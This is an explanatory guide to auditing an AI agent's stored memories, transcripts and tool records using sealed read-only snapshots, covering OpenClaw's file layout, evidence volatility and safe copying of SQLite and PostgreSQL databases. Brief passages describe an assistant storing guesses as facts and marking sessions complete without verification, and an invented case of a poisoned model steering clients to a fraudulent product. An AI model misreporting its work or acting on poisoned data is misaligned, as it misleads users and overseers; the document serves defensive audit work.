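# Auditing an AI agent's stored state with sealed, read-only snapshots

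## What an AI agent stores, and why an audit needs a fixed copy

An audit of an AI agent's stored state examines the memories, transcripts, tool records and settings the agent has left in databases and files. It aims to establish what the agent did and how reliable its records are. The databases and files keep changing while the agent runs, so the auditors work from a copy fixed at one moment. They need to be able to show later that nobody has altered the copy, and to let others read it without changing it. They also publish the queries behind their figures so that anyone with the copy can rerun them.

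### What an agent is and what it writes down

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software around the model runs a loop. It gives the model a request and relevant background from earlier work. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or sending an email. The software carries out the action through a program called a tool and passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next step.

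Much of what an agent does leaves a record. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) traced the records of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared disk images from before and after each one to see which files had changed. Nearly all of the agent's data was in one hidden folder.

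| Kind of record | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|
| Settings, including the choice of model and permissions | `openclaw.json`, with earlier versions in backup files |
| Personality, user profile and long-term memory | text files in the `workspace` folder |
| Daily memory notes | one text file per day in `workspace/memory` |
| Search index over the memories | a database file in `memory` |
| Conversations and tool calls | one transcript file per session |
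| Scheduled tasks and their run history | the `cron` folder |
| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw`, outside the main folder |

The transcripts are the most detailed of these. Each tool call has one entry with the tool's name and the arguments the model supplied, and a matching entry with the result, the time and an error flag. Transcripts may also include the model's reasoning, but the providers of some leading models return only a summary of it.

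Agent state is everything an agent has stored that can affect or document what it does, and a store is any one database, file or index that holds part of it. Old records can affect new actions in several ways. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, give these examples: a stored preference can silently set the arguments of a tool call, a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. A false memory found in an audit may therefore have caused some of the agent's later actions.

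### Why a live store gives different answers

Two people who ask the same question of a running agent's store an hour apart can get different answers that are both correct, often because the agent has kept working and added sessions, tool calls and memories. Other changes are harder to notice. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves memories during a conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts from the new date. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates memories. This means a store can change without a user request. Records also disappear. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logging starts up, so an auditor who arrives two days after an incident may find no log of it.

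Overwriting does the most damage because it leaves no sign that an earlier value existed. *LEDGER* (2026) tested this with Mem0, an agent memory system that updates memories in place. Of 93 questions about the state of things at an earlier date, Mem0 answered 27 correctly and answered another 27 with a value from a later date. The paper's own system answered 69 correctly, and a model given the whole history answered 74 correctly.

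A system that keeps its own history avoids part of the problem. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that tracks every change to a memory, with the agent and session it came from, and developers can return to an earlier version. The log is a great help to an auditor, but it is part of the live system and developers can redact content from it, so two auditors who read it at different times could still see different histories. Gruber and Hilgert instead rebuild old versions of OpenClaw's memory files from the read and write operations in its transcripts. This fails wherever a person edited a file directly, because the transcripts hold only what the agent did through its tools.

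### An invented example

The assistant in this example and all its numbers are invented. It keeps its records in SQLite, a widely used database program that stores a whole database as one ordinary file. The file holds 60 sessions, each a conversation or task from start to finish, along with 4,200 tool calls and 1,000 memories. The memories include 140 guesses that the model stored as facts. For example, it might have inferred a user's time zone from one late message and saved it as though the user had stated it. The assistant marked 52 of the 60 sessions as completed.

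The auditors want to know whether they can trust the assistant's memory and its reports. Of its 1,000 memories, 140 (14 percent) are guesses. Some of those guesses may be correct, and some of the other 860 memories may be wrong for other reasons. The agent marked 52 sessions (87 percent) as complete, but nobody has yet compared those marks with what happened.

Stored guesses are a realistic worry. The experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) involved no attacker. After the starting step, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, from what it had read, yet false records still reached 99 percent of the store. The experiment was built to study this effect, so its extreme result does not show how common such errors are in ordinary use. It does show that a search for intruders can miss them, because there is no injected content to find.

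### Snapshot, seal and query set

A snapshot is a copy of one or more stores as they stood at a stated moment. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and in practice it changes if any bit of the data changes. Auditors list a snapshot's files in a manifest, with the size and hash of each, and then compute the hash of the manifest. The seal is the manifest's hash, fixed by a signature or an outside timestamp so that anyone can detect a later change. Read-only access means that the system itself prevents a reader from changing the data, rather than relying on an instruction not to. A query is a question written so that a database can execute it, and the query set consists of the published queries, their expected results and the software versions used. Contamination is the presence of records that are not what the analysis takes them to be, such as simulated readings labelled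 as measurements. For example, the 140 guesses contaminate any analysis that treats all 1,000 memories as facts.

In the invented audit, the auditors take a snapshot of the assistant's file and seal it immediately. An outside reader who later receives the copy recomputes the hashes and compares them with the sealed manifest. A match shows that the data is what the auditors sealed. The reader then opens the copy with read-only access, so that reading it cannot alter it, and runs the query set. If the query for completed sessions returns 52, it confirms the published figure as a count. If it returns something else, the reader and the auditors can look for the mistake together in the same data. The 140 guesses stay in the copy because deleting them would break the seal and destroy the evidence of what the assistant had stored. The queries count them separately.

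Some researchers already work much like this with their own experimental data. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, uses a frozen snapshot of a SQLite database with recorded hashes. Checks reject the data if a hash has changed, and one command regenerates every empirical figure in the paper. Researchers can also use fixed records to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time. *A²E* (2026) presents an auditing system for agents that stores each run in a database, so users can compute a new measure from old runs without running the agent again.

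### Origins in digital forensics

Investigators worked out most of this procedure before AI agents existed, in digital forensics, which is the collection and analysis of data as evidence while preserving its integrity and documenting its handling. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-86, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Under the guide, when evidence may matter in legal or disciplinary proceedings, analysts should examine only a copy, verify both the original and the copy, and maintain a chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it.

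The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), does not cover analysis of the evidence. It defines a digital evidence copy as the evidence together with a means of verifying it, which is close to a sealed snapshot. It also distinguishes spoliation, which is any change that lowers the value of the evidence, from tampering, which is deliberate. An auditor who opens the assistant's only database with write access and accidentally changes a record has committed spoliation.

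Baggili and Behzadan (2019) introduced the idea of treating AI systems themselves as the subject of forensic work in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, presented at a workshop in February 2020. They wanted investigators to be able to determine what sequence of events led to a failure, whether someone had caused it maliciously, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. Their plan covered a model's training, the model itself, the application around it and the machines it runs on. Gruber and Hilgert place their study of OpenClaw in the last two of these areas.

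Baggili and Behzadan limited the field to evidence about failures. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, object that this leaves out cases in which an AI system supplies evidence without having failed, such as when someone used it to commit a crime. The objection also applies to audits, because the auditors of the invented assistant are still trying to find out whether anything has gone wrong.

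The older standards also need adapting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, accept them as foundations but note that they do not describe prompts, tool-call traces or the changing state of a deployed system in any detail. Kent and colleagues describe verifying a copy by checking that its hash matches the original's. This works for a stored disk whose contents don't change, but a running agent may write to its database a second after the copy is complete, after which the original no longer matches. Whoever takes the snapshot has to record its hash immediately, because a later comparison with the live store cannot show whether the copy was faithful.

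### Three meanings of "reproducible"

"Reproducible" can mean that people can get the same answer from the same copy, collect the same data again, or make the agent behave the same way again. A sealed snapshot offers only the first of these.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, in many cases agreeing almost to the last bit. ISO/IEC 27037 uses "repeatability" for getting the same results on the same equipment and "reproducibility" for getting them on different equipment. Both standards concern the auditors' work, so a result can meet them and still be wrong. If the assistant marked an unfinished session as completed, every rerun of the query will count that session as completed, on any computer.

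A second examiner can copy a seized disk again and get the same data, but the assistant's file will have changed by the next day. A second snapshot is therefore new data. The National Academies use a separate term, replicability, for consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data, and they add that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean something was wrong. If next month's snapshot contains a smaller share of guesses, the assistant may have changed, and the count of 140 can still be correct for its date.

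Making the agent repeat its behaviour is harder still. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could lead OpenClaw either to create a scheduled job or to edit a text file of periodic tasks, which leaves evidence in different places. To measure this variation, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them 0.69, while the final text matched exactly in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, so an agent can do a task properly twice and leave two different records. The models are older and ran at temperature 1.0, which allows a good deal of randomness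 in word choice.

Lowering the temperature to zero does not remove the problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models play a six-seat game, repeating the same set-up ten times. The ten games produced 5.5 distinct sequences of moves on average at temperature zero, against 6.6 at temperature 0.7. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) traces such variation in hosted models to arithmetic rounding and to how servers batch requests, and it reports how often the replayed actions match instead of promising an exact repeat. A model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, did replay exactly. An exact replay of an agent would also require the same memory files and the same answers from outside services as in the first run.

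## Choosing which records to collect, and in what order

Auditors need a list of what exists before they copy anything, because an agent may delete some of its records within hours. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a guide for system administrators, recommends starting collection by listing the systems involved, the records on them that are likely to matter, and which of those records will disappear soonest. It also advises collecting too much when in doubt and leaving analysis until collection is finished.

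### Building the inventory

Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw is a good model for auditing an agent whose records nobody has mapped. They first read the program's source code to see where it could store data. They then compared disk images to list every file that an action had created, deleted, renamed or modified, along with changed timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. Auditors can do all this on a test installation, without touching the agent under audit.

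Gruber and Hilgert sort the results into five "planes", each covering one aspect of the agent. The locations below are from the version they studied.

| Plane | What auditors can learn from it | Where OpenClaw kept the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | how the model arrived at a choice | reasoning text or summaries in the session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | what the agent was set up to be and allowed to do | `openclaw.json` and its backups, personality files, saved credentials |
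| Knowledge and recall | what information it had stored | memory files in `workspace`, and a vector index in `memory` for searching them by meaning |
| Communication and input/output | who exchanged messages with it, and through which app | messages in the transcripts, and files from users in `media/inbound` |
| Actions and effects | what it did | tool calls in the transcripts, schedules in `cron`, and helper-agent records in `subagents/runs.json` |

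Gruber and Hilgert checked these categories against published studies of the ChatGPT mobile app and of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building groups of agents. Every AI-specific record in both studies fit one of the five categories. The AutoGen study listed no records under reasoning or actions, partly because its investigators had not considered those as kinds of evidence. An empty category in an inventory is therefore a reason to search again. The categories still come from close study of a single system, and Gruber and Hilgert want hands-on work with other agents before treating them as general.

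Two details of OpenClaw could mislead an auditor who has the right files. When a user deleted a session, the program renamed the transcript and removed it from the session index but left the file on disk, so an auditor who worked from the index would miss it. The main agent could also start subagents, temporary helpers for part of a task, and their transcripts labeled the main agent's instructions as messages from a "user". An auditor who counted those messages as human requests would overstate how closely the agent was supervised.

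Some useful records lie outside the agent's own folders. Staeves and colleagues list the records that AI systems leave at every stage from planning to use, and their list works well as a cross-check. It includes backups, version histories and model providers' usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence left when investigators can't reach the model. For example, if a provider billed for requests on a day with no transcripts, some transcripts are probably missing. Staeves and colleagues also point out that configuration files can reveal which other records exist, so it makes sense to read them early.

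A map of this kind goes out of date quickly. Gruber and Hilgert studied version 2026.2.2-3 on Debian Linux only. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the program now keeps sessions and transcripts in one SQLite database per agent, and older installations may still contain the previous files. An auditor who followed the published map could copy those old files and miss everything the agent had done since the change. Auditors should therefore repeat the comparison of disk images on the exact version they are auditing. OpenClaw can also run in a remote mode, in which the database is on another machine and the user's own computer does not show the agent's real state.

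### Finding out what will be deleted

The inventory should give a deletion time for each record. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* lists the current defaults:

- OpenClaw prunes the sessions of isolated scheduled runs after 24 hours.
- It keeps the history of finished scheduled runs for 7 days, up to 2,000 entries per job.
- After 30 days without activity it archives ordinary sessions and deletes some automated ones.
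- When an agent's sessions take up more than 10 gigabytes, it starts removing the oldest archived material.

An operator can switch this maintenance to a mode that only reports what it would delete. This is worth doing before a long collection, but scheduled runs have a separate setting. The switch changes the agent's settings, so the auditors should copy the originals first.

Restarting the agent can also destroy evidence. The version Gruber and Hilgert studied cleaned up runtime logs only at start-or after a change to the logging settings, so an agent that had run for a week without interruption might still have a week of logs. A restart would delete most of them. These logs record tool calls independently of the transcripts, so a call that appears only in the logs suggests that someone has edited the transcript. Brezinski and Killalea's general rule is not to shut a system down until collection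 is complete.

### The order of volatility

Investigators call the sequence from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest-lived the order of volatility. Brezinski and Killalea's version starts with a computer's processor and memory, continues through temporary files and disks, and ends with archival media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on specialised chips and may be overwritten during a single request.
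2. The assembled context window, meaning the full text given to the model for one request, with its instructions and any retrieved documents.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The main memory of the computer that runs the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for relevant passages.
7. Saved records of tool calls, and the agent's memory.
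8. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and saved copies from earlier in training.
9. Training data and the record of how the developer made the model.

Auditors should start with the highest item on the list that they can reach. Nobody has yet tested this proposed order across a set of real investigations, and some products don't fit it. For example, OpenClaw's register of subagent runs is on the seventh level, but by default an entry became eligible for removal 60 minutes after its creation, while the runtime logs, two levels higher, lasted at least a day. Auditors who know a product's actual deletion times should go by those instead.

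### Why the shortest-lived evidence depends on earlier logging

Investigators cannot go back and collect the first three items after an incident. The software assembles a context window, sends it to the model and discards it before anyone knows that the request will matter, so a copy exists only if some part of the system was already saving it. Recovering accelerator memory is harder still. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it "largely aspirational", and it usually requires special monitoring set up beforehand.

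OpenClaw did not save the full prompt sent to the model. Gruber and Hilgert found partial substitutes, including a report in the session index that names the memory files included in the prompt. This report was sometimes missing and sometimes covered only the latest request. The runtime logs listed the tools available to the model for a run but did not name the session, so an investigator had to match log entries to sessions by time.

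This gap limits what an audit can establish about causes. Suppose the invented assistant schedules a meeting at the wrong hour, and its database contains a wrong guess about the user's time zone. The database shows that the guess existed before the meeting, but only the saved context, or a log of which memories the software retrieved, would show that the model received the guess when it chose the hour.

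*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) uses the judgement of 23 experts to list what operators should record in case someone attacks an agent. It recommends storing the full context in tamper-proof form, along with every memory read and write, the tools the agent actually used, and the versions of its components. The paper acknowledges that this requires storage and processing and reduces privacy. An operator who can't record everything could still log the identifiers of the memories retrieved for each request, which take up little space and would settle the time-zone question.

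### What different investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, its training data and the record of how the developer trained it. Grey-box access covers the deployed system around the model: logs, prompts, retrieval stores, tool-call records and settings. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and timing, and has to ask for anything else.

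An invented example illustrates the difference. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that the suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. These findings support a conclusion with medium confidence. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. A regulator with black-box access can show that the outputs were harmful, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in what the firm fed it. By then the provider has also updated the model, so the regulator can't test the original.

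The provider therefore often holds the evidence that best explains an incident, while the people who first notice the harm have the least access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that their access levels are a simplification, because real access tends to be patchy. A provider may have complete access to a model but none to the memory files on a customer's computer. Those files may matter more than the model's weights in an audit of stored state.

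### When the model runs on the user's own computer

People who run a model locally have its weights, though usually not its training data. How full a record they have of its use depends on the software. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each, on both Windows and Linux, shut the machines down normally and searched the disks.

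LM Studio saved all ten prompts and all the replies, with times and model names. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line but no replies. With llama.cpp, the computer's command history preserved prompts included in the command that launched the program. Prompts typed in its interactive mode left nothing on disk and may be recoverable only from a copy of the computer's memory taken while the program was running.

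Ollama's history file does not record requests sent through its programming interface, which is how agent software normally sends them. An auditor who found the file empty could wrongly conclude that nobody had used the model. LM Studio keeps these requests in a separate folder, but the ten-prompt test did not cover recovering them from it. With either program, the agent's own transcripts may be the best record of what it sent to the model.

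Local software makes it easier to identify the model. For each downloaded model, Ollama stores a small file listing the hashes of the model's parts, so an auditor can establish exactly which model was installed. With a hosted model, an outside auditor usually has only the version name that the provider reports.

### A checklist for the invented assistant

The auditors of the invented assistant have grey-box access, meaning they can reach its database, its software and the machine it runs on, but not the model's weights. They need seven items.

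| Item | What to collect | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | the SQLite file | What did the assistant store, and how many of its memories are guesses? |
| Write-ahead log | the companion file of recent changes not yet merged into the database | What did the assistant do just before the snapshot? |
| Settings | settings files, their backups and the command that started the assistant | Did the assistant have permission to do what it did? |
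| Prompts | its standing instructions, and saved context windows if there are any | Did someone instruct it to save guesses as facts? |
| Model version | the exact name the provider reports, and the dates of any changes | Did one model produce most of the guesses? |
| Code version | the version of the assistant's software, with any local modifications | What caused the software to mark 52 sessions as completed? |
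| Clock offset | the difference between the machine's clock and standard time | Did an action come before or after an event recorded elsewhere? |

The command used to start the agent belongs with the settings because some options are not saved in a settings file. *Manage sessions*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lists several launch options, including additional settings and tool connections, that users must supply again when they resume a session. An auditor who read only the standard settings files could get the agent's permissions wrong.

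The model version is the hardest item to establish for a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model, settings and retrieved data that produced it, which they say the field still lacks. Until providers offer it, the auditors should save any version name the assistant recorded from each response and report it as the provider's statement.

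The code version determines what the stored values mean. The assistant's software might mark a session as completed when the user confirms the result or when the model stops calling tools, and the figure of 52 means something different in each case. Auditors can't assume that the code they are reading is the version that wrote the data. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) could not prove that the database they audited matched either of the code versions involved.

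The clock offset takes a minute to record and is very hard to reconstruct later. Brezinski and Killalea advise recording it for every system and noting whether each timestamp is in local time or UTC. Suppose the assistant's clock is ten minutes fast. It sends an email at 14:00 and records the time as 14:10. At 14:05, according to the user's phone, which has the correct time, the user tells it to send the email. Without the offset, the assistant seems to have followed the instruction, when it acted five minutes before receiving it.

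## Copying a database while the agent is running

While the invented assistant is running, its newest records may be in the write-ahead log, which is a separate file from the main database file. If the auditors copy only the main file, the copy can open normally but return wrong results.

### How the write-ahead log works

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. By default, SQLite copies the original content into a separate file, the rollback journal, before changing the main file directly. If a crash interrupts the transaction, SQLite uses the journal to undo the partial change.

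Developers can switch on a write-ahead log instead. SQLite's *Write-Ahead Logging* gives higher speed in most situations as the first advantage. The original content stays in the main file and the changes go into the log. SQLite's documentation describes the process:

1. The assistant saves a memory. SQLite stores data in pages, typically of about 4 kilobytes, and it appends a new version of each affected page to the log.
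2. SQLite appends a record that marks the transaction as committed. The memory now counts as saved, although the main file has not changed.
3. When a program starts to read, SQLite notes the position of the last commit in the log. The reader gets the latest version of each page before that position, or the main file's version if the log has none. Later commits don't affect this reader, who sees the database as it stood at one moment.
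4. When the log reaches about 1,000 pages, or 4 megabytes, SQLite runs a checkpoint, which copies the pages from the log into the main file.
5. Once the main file has everything and nobody is reading from the log, the next write starts again at the beginning of the log and overwrites the old content.

SQLite flushes the log to disk before a checkpoint starts copying it into the main file, and flushes the main file to disk before reusing the log. The two files together therefore always contain every committed transaction, even in the middle of a checkpoint.

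A checkpoint can't go past the position of any program that is still reading. If at least one program is always reading, no checkpoint finishes and the log keeps growing. An auditor who leaves a long query open on the live database can cause this.

The log has the same name as the database with `-wal` added. There is usually a third file, ending in `-shm`, which helps programs find pages in the log. According to SQLite's notes on the file format, this third file holds no database content and SQLite can rebuild it from the log, so a copy doesn't need it.

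### What a copy of the main file leaves out

In the invented audit, 35 of the 1,000 memories are still in the log, and 20 of those are guesses. This could easily happen on a quiet day. If saving a memory changed five pages, 35 memories would add only 175 pages to the log, well short of the 1,000 that trigger a checkpoint.

| | Main file alone | Main file and log |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | 965 | 1,000 |
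| Guesses stored as facts | 120 | 140 |
| Share of guesses | 12.4% | 14% |

The incomplete copy opens normally and passes SQLite's built-in integrity check, because the main file is a complete database as of the last checkpoint. Its hash also matches when recomputed, since a hash can show that a file has changed but not that data was missing when the copy was made.

The missing memories also differ from the rest. The log holds the newest changes, and 57 percent of its memories are guesses, compared with 12.4 percent of the older ones. An auditor with only the main file would not see this increase, so they would have no reason to look for a recent change, such as the provider switching the model.

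Copying both files at different moments can do more damage. In *How exactly does corruption happen during WAL checkpoint?*, forum user esiy (2024) asked what would happen if a backup program copied the main file and then the log during a checkpoint. Dan Kennedy, one of SQLite's developers, answered that the copy could be corrupt. A checkpoint skips any page that has a newer version later in the log, even if a reader prevents it from copying that newer version yet. The main file may then hold the new version of one page and the old version of another that has to match it, while the newer version of the second page is only in the log.

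Another participant, Simon Slavin, expected SQLite to find an uncorrupted combination of the two files. Kennedy's answer is more convincing because it explains how the damage happens. SQLite's documentation also warns that separating a database from its log can corrupt it. A corrupt copy is easier to notice than the copy with 965 memories, because the integrity check will often report it.

Forcing a checkpoint and then copying the main file is not a good way around this. The checkpoint changes the original, and the default kind stops early if another program is reading. The agent can also save a new memory between the checkpoint and the copy. On older versions of SQLite, forcing a checkpoint also carries a small risk to the live database. Before version 3.51.3, released in March 2026, SQLite had a bug that could corrupt a database if two connections wrote or ran checkpoints at the same instant,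 and an auditor who forces a checkpoint adds a second connection. The bug was so rare that the developers could trigger it only with special test code.

### Four ways to make the copy

| Method | Is the copy consistent? | Do deleted records survive? | Does it affect the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and copy the files | Yes, if no other program is writing and the copy includes any remaining log | Often in the main file, but a clean shutdown deletes the log | Yes, a clean shutdown merges the log into the main file |
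| Copy all the files from a filesystem snapshot | Yes, after SQLite's automatic recovery | Often, in the main file and the log | No |
| Use SQLite's backup interface | Yes | Often, in unused space in the copy | It locks the database for reading but leaves the records alone |
| Run `VACUUM INTO` | Yes | No | It reads the database but leaves the records alone |

Deleted records can survive because SQLite usually marks their space as free without erasing it. The old text stays until new data overwrites it, so an investigator may be able to recover a memory the agent deleted. Developers can prevent this by turning on a setting that overwrites deleted content.

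**Stopping the agent** is the simplest method, but the last program to close the database normally runs a checkpoint and deletes the log, along with any older versions of pages still in it. The log usually remains if the agent crashes or if the last program to disconnect had read-only access, so auditors should look for it even after a shutdown. Stopping the agent also interrupts its work, and restarting it may delete other records, as with OpenClaw's runtime logs.

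**A filesystem snapshot**, which some storage systems offer, preserves every file on a volume as it stood at one instant. When SQLite opens a database copied from the snapshot, it behaves as if the computer had lost power at that moment. According to SQLite's guide to database corruption, it recovers automatically and rolls back any partly written transaction, provided the log or rollback journal is still beside the database. The auditors therefore have to copy every file from the same snapshot. They should also check where the snapshot is taken, because under one common setting SQLite doesn't wait for each commit to reach the disk. A cloud provider's snapshot of a virtual disk may then miss commits that are still in the operating system's memory.

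**The backup interface** is a set of functions that a program can call to copy an SQLite database. According to SQLite's guide, the copy is bit-for-bit identical to the source as it was when copying began. A program can copy a few pages at a time and release the database in between, but if another process writes during a pause, the copy usually starts again from the beginning. The guide's example waits a quarter of a second after every five pages. At that rate, a database of 10,000 pages, or about 40 megabytes, would take more than eight minutes to copy, and an agent that saved something every minute would keep restarting the process.

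The solution is to copy all the pages in one step. With a rollback journal, this stops the agent from writing until the copy is finished. With a write-ahead log, the agent can keep writing, because readers don't block writers. According to SQLite's reference page *Online Backup API*, a backup can fail temporarily if it can't get a lock, so the auditors' script should check for a message that the copy is complete.

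**`VACUUM INTO`** writes the current records into a new, compact file. SQLite's documentation describes the result as a consistent snapshot with "no forensic traces" of deleted content. This makes it a poor choice for the only copy but a good one for a version that outsiders will read, because it won't reveal personal details that a user has deleted. An interruption can leave an incomplete file. SQLite may also renumber the rows of a table that has no permanent numeric key, so a finding that cites row 412 of the original could point to a different memory in the copy.

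SQLite also offers a program, `sqlite3_rsync`, that copies a live database to another machine over an encrypted connection. Whichever method they use, the auditors should not add code to the agent that reads the database file directly. On Unix systems, if any part of a program opens and closes the file without going through SQLite, the operating system cancels every lock the program holds on it. Two processes may then write at once and corrupt the live database. Even code that reads only the first 16 bytes to check the file type can cause this. A separate copying program does not cancel the agent's locks. SQLite added extra protection against the problem in November 2025, but its developers say it doesn't cover every case.

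### Why auditors should keep two copies

The raw main file and log are useful because they may contain deleted memories and earlier versions of changed ones. SQLite overwrites the log from the beginning and doesn't normally shorten it, so pages from before the last checkpoint can remain near the end of the log. A query won't show them, but a forensic tool might. A consistent copy gives everyone a single file on which to run the same queries.

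Opening the raw files in the ordinary way can destroy evidence, because SQLite may merge the log into the main file and delete the log when the auditor closes the database. In the invented audit, the safest approach is to copy the main file and the log from a filesystem snapshot, record their hashes and store them unopened. The auditors then duplicate those files, open the duplicate, check that it has 1,000 memories, and use the backup interface to make a single-file copy for queries. A later section covers the settings for opening that copy safely.

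If the storage system has no snapshot feature, the auditors can suspend every process that uses the database, copy the files, and then resume the processes. A suspended process keeps its connection open, so SQLite doesn't run the final checkpoint that a shutdown would trigger.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, describe an agent that had to recover data from a damaged SQLite database and altered the evidence by opening the only copy before saving the log. They wrote a rule that blocked commands likely to change the database until the agent had copied the whole folder, or at least the database and its log. An early version of the rule missed databases that the agent opened through Python.

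With the final rule, the agent made a complete copy first and passed all four attempts at the relevant tasks, compared with three of four without the rule. Four attempts are too few to show that the rule improved the results, and Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that makes the software for enforcing it. Copying first still makes sense because an extra copy takes few resources and merging a log is irreversible.

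### Databases in memory and on servers

Some agent databases exist only in the computer's memory while they are running. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes one that runs inside a web browser and saves to a file only when the application exports a snapshot. Anyone who copies that file gets the last export, which could be hours old, so auditors would have to trigger a new one first. Exporting and reloading databases of up to about 2 megabytes took only 44 milliseconds on average.

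Larger systems often use PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a server and has its own write-ahead log. Copying its data folder with ordinary tools while the server is running causes the same kind of trouble as with SQLite. PostgreSQL comes with two programs that avoid it:

- `pg_dump` exports one database as it stood when the export began, while other users go on reading and writing. Like `VACUUM INTO`, it leaves out deleted rows.
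- `pg_basebackup` copies the server's files along with the part of the log needed to make them consistent. It comes closest to the raw SQLite files.

When a program changes a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one until a clean-up process removes it. A copy made with `pg_basebackup` may therefore still contain the earlier text of a memory that the agent has since changed. Starting a server on that copy can trigger the clean-up, so the auditors should work on a duplicate here too.

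### Copying several stores at one moment

Each of these methods can produce a good copy of one database, but many agents have several stores. Suppose the assistant kept its search index in a separate file. The auditors copy the database at 14:00 and the index at 14:03, and in between the assistant saves memory 1,001. The copied index points to a memory that the copied database doesn't contain, so it looks as if somebody deleted the memory, even though both copies are accurate.

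A filesystem snapshot solves most of this problem if all the stores are on the same volume. Suspending the agent and every other program that writes to the stores also works, even if the stores are on different disks. When SQLite uses write-ahead logs, it commits a transaction that spans two database files separately in each file, so a snapshot taken between the two commits would still contain only half of the transaction.

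Both methods may be unavailable if one of the stores belongs to an outside company, such as a hosted search service. The auditors then have to copy the stores one after another, and they should copy the index before the database. Every memory in the copied index will then also be in the copied database, unless the assistant deleted it between the two copies. The copied database may contain a few newer memories that the copied index lacks, but these are easy to recognise from their dates.

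Recording when each copy started and finished also helps. If the first copy began at 14:00, the auditors can limit comparisons between stores to records from before then. This works well for records that never change, such as tool calls. It doesn't work for a setting or memory that the agent overwrites, because the copy may contain only a version written at 14:02. The same problem occurs on a single PostgreSQL server when `pg_dumpall` exports several databases one after another. Each export is consistent in itself, but they don't all show the same moment.

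### Testing a copy by restoring it

A copy that nobody has restored may be unusable when someone needs it. The auditors should restore a duplicate of the copy on a separate machine, run the integrity check and look for the newest records they expect. They could also count the assistant's memories through a normal connection to the live database just before and just after copying. If both counts are 1,000 and the restored copy has 965, the copy is missing memories.

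Comparing restored copies with one another is much less informative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined this in a simulated environment for testing agents. They replaced the language model with a fixed set of rules so that the model would not add variation. At various points in a task, they saved the state, restored it as five clones and compared the clones' hashes.

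All 144 checks passed, covering 108 distinct states. Small changes, such as altering a counter or dropping the last message, were made to 15 of the saved states to test whether the check could detect a difference. The check caught all 45 changes.

They then made the simulated tools fail at random, as real tools sometimes do. A program generates such failures from a stream of numbers that looks random but is fixed by a starting value, the seed. When the snapshot was taken, the live run was partway through its stream, but the snapshot did not record its position. The clones all started from the same seed and at the same position in the stream, which differed from the live run's.

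| | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the five clones disagreed with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States in which the restored copy diverged from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same comparison after saving the position in the stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The clones agreed because they all lacked the same piece of information. Comparing them with each other could not have revealed this, and neither could the planted changes, which affected only data the snapshot contained. Similarly, if the auditors restored the assistant's main file five times without the log, all five copies would show 965 memories and have identical hashes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the problem by comparing the clones with the live run. A state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps also matched the live run in all 24 cases, so it could serve as the reference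 if the original run were no longer available.

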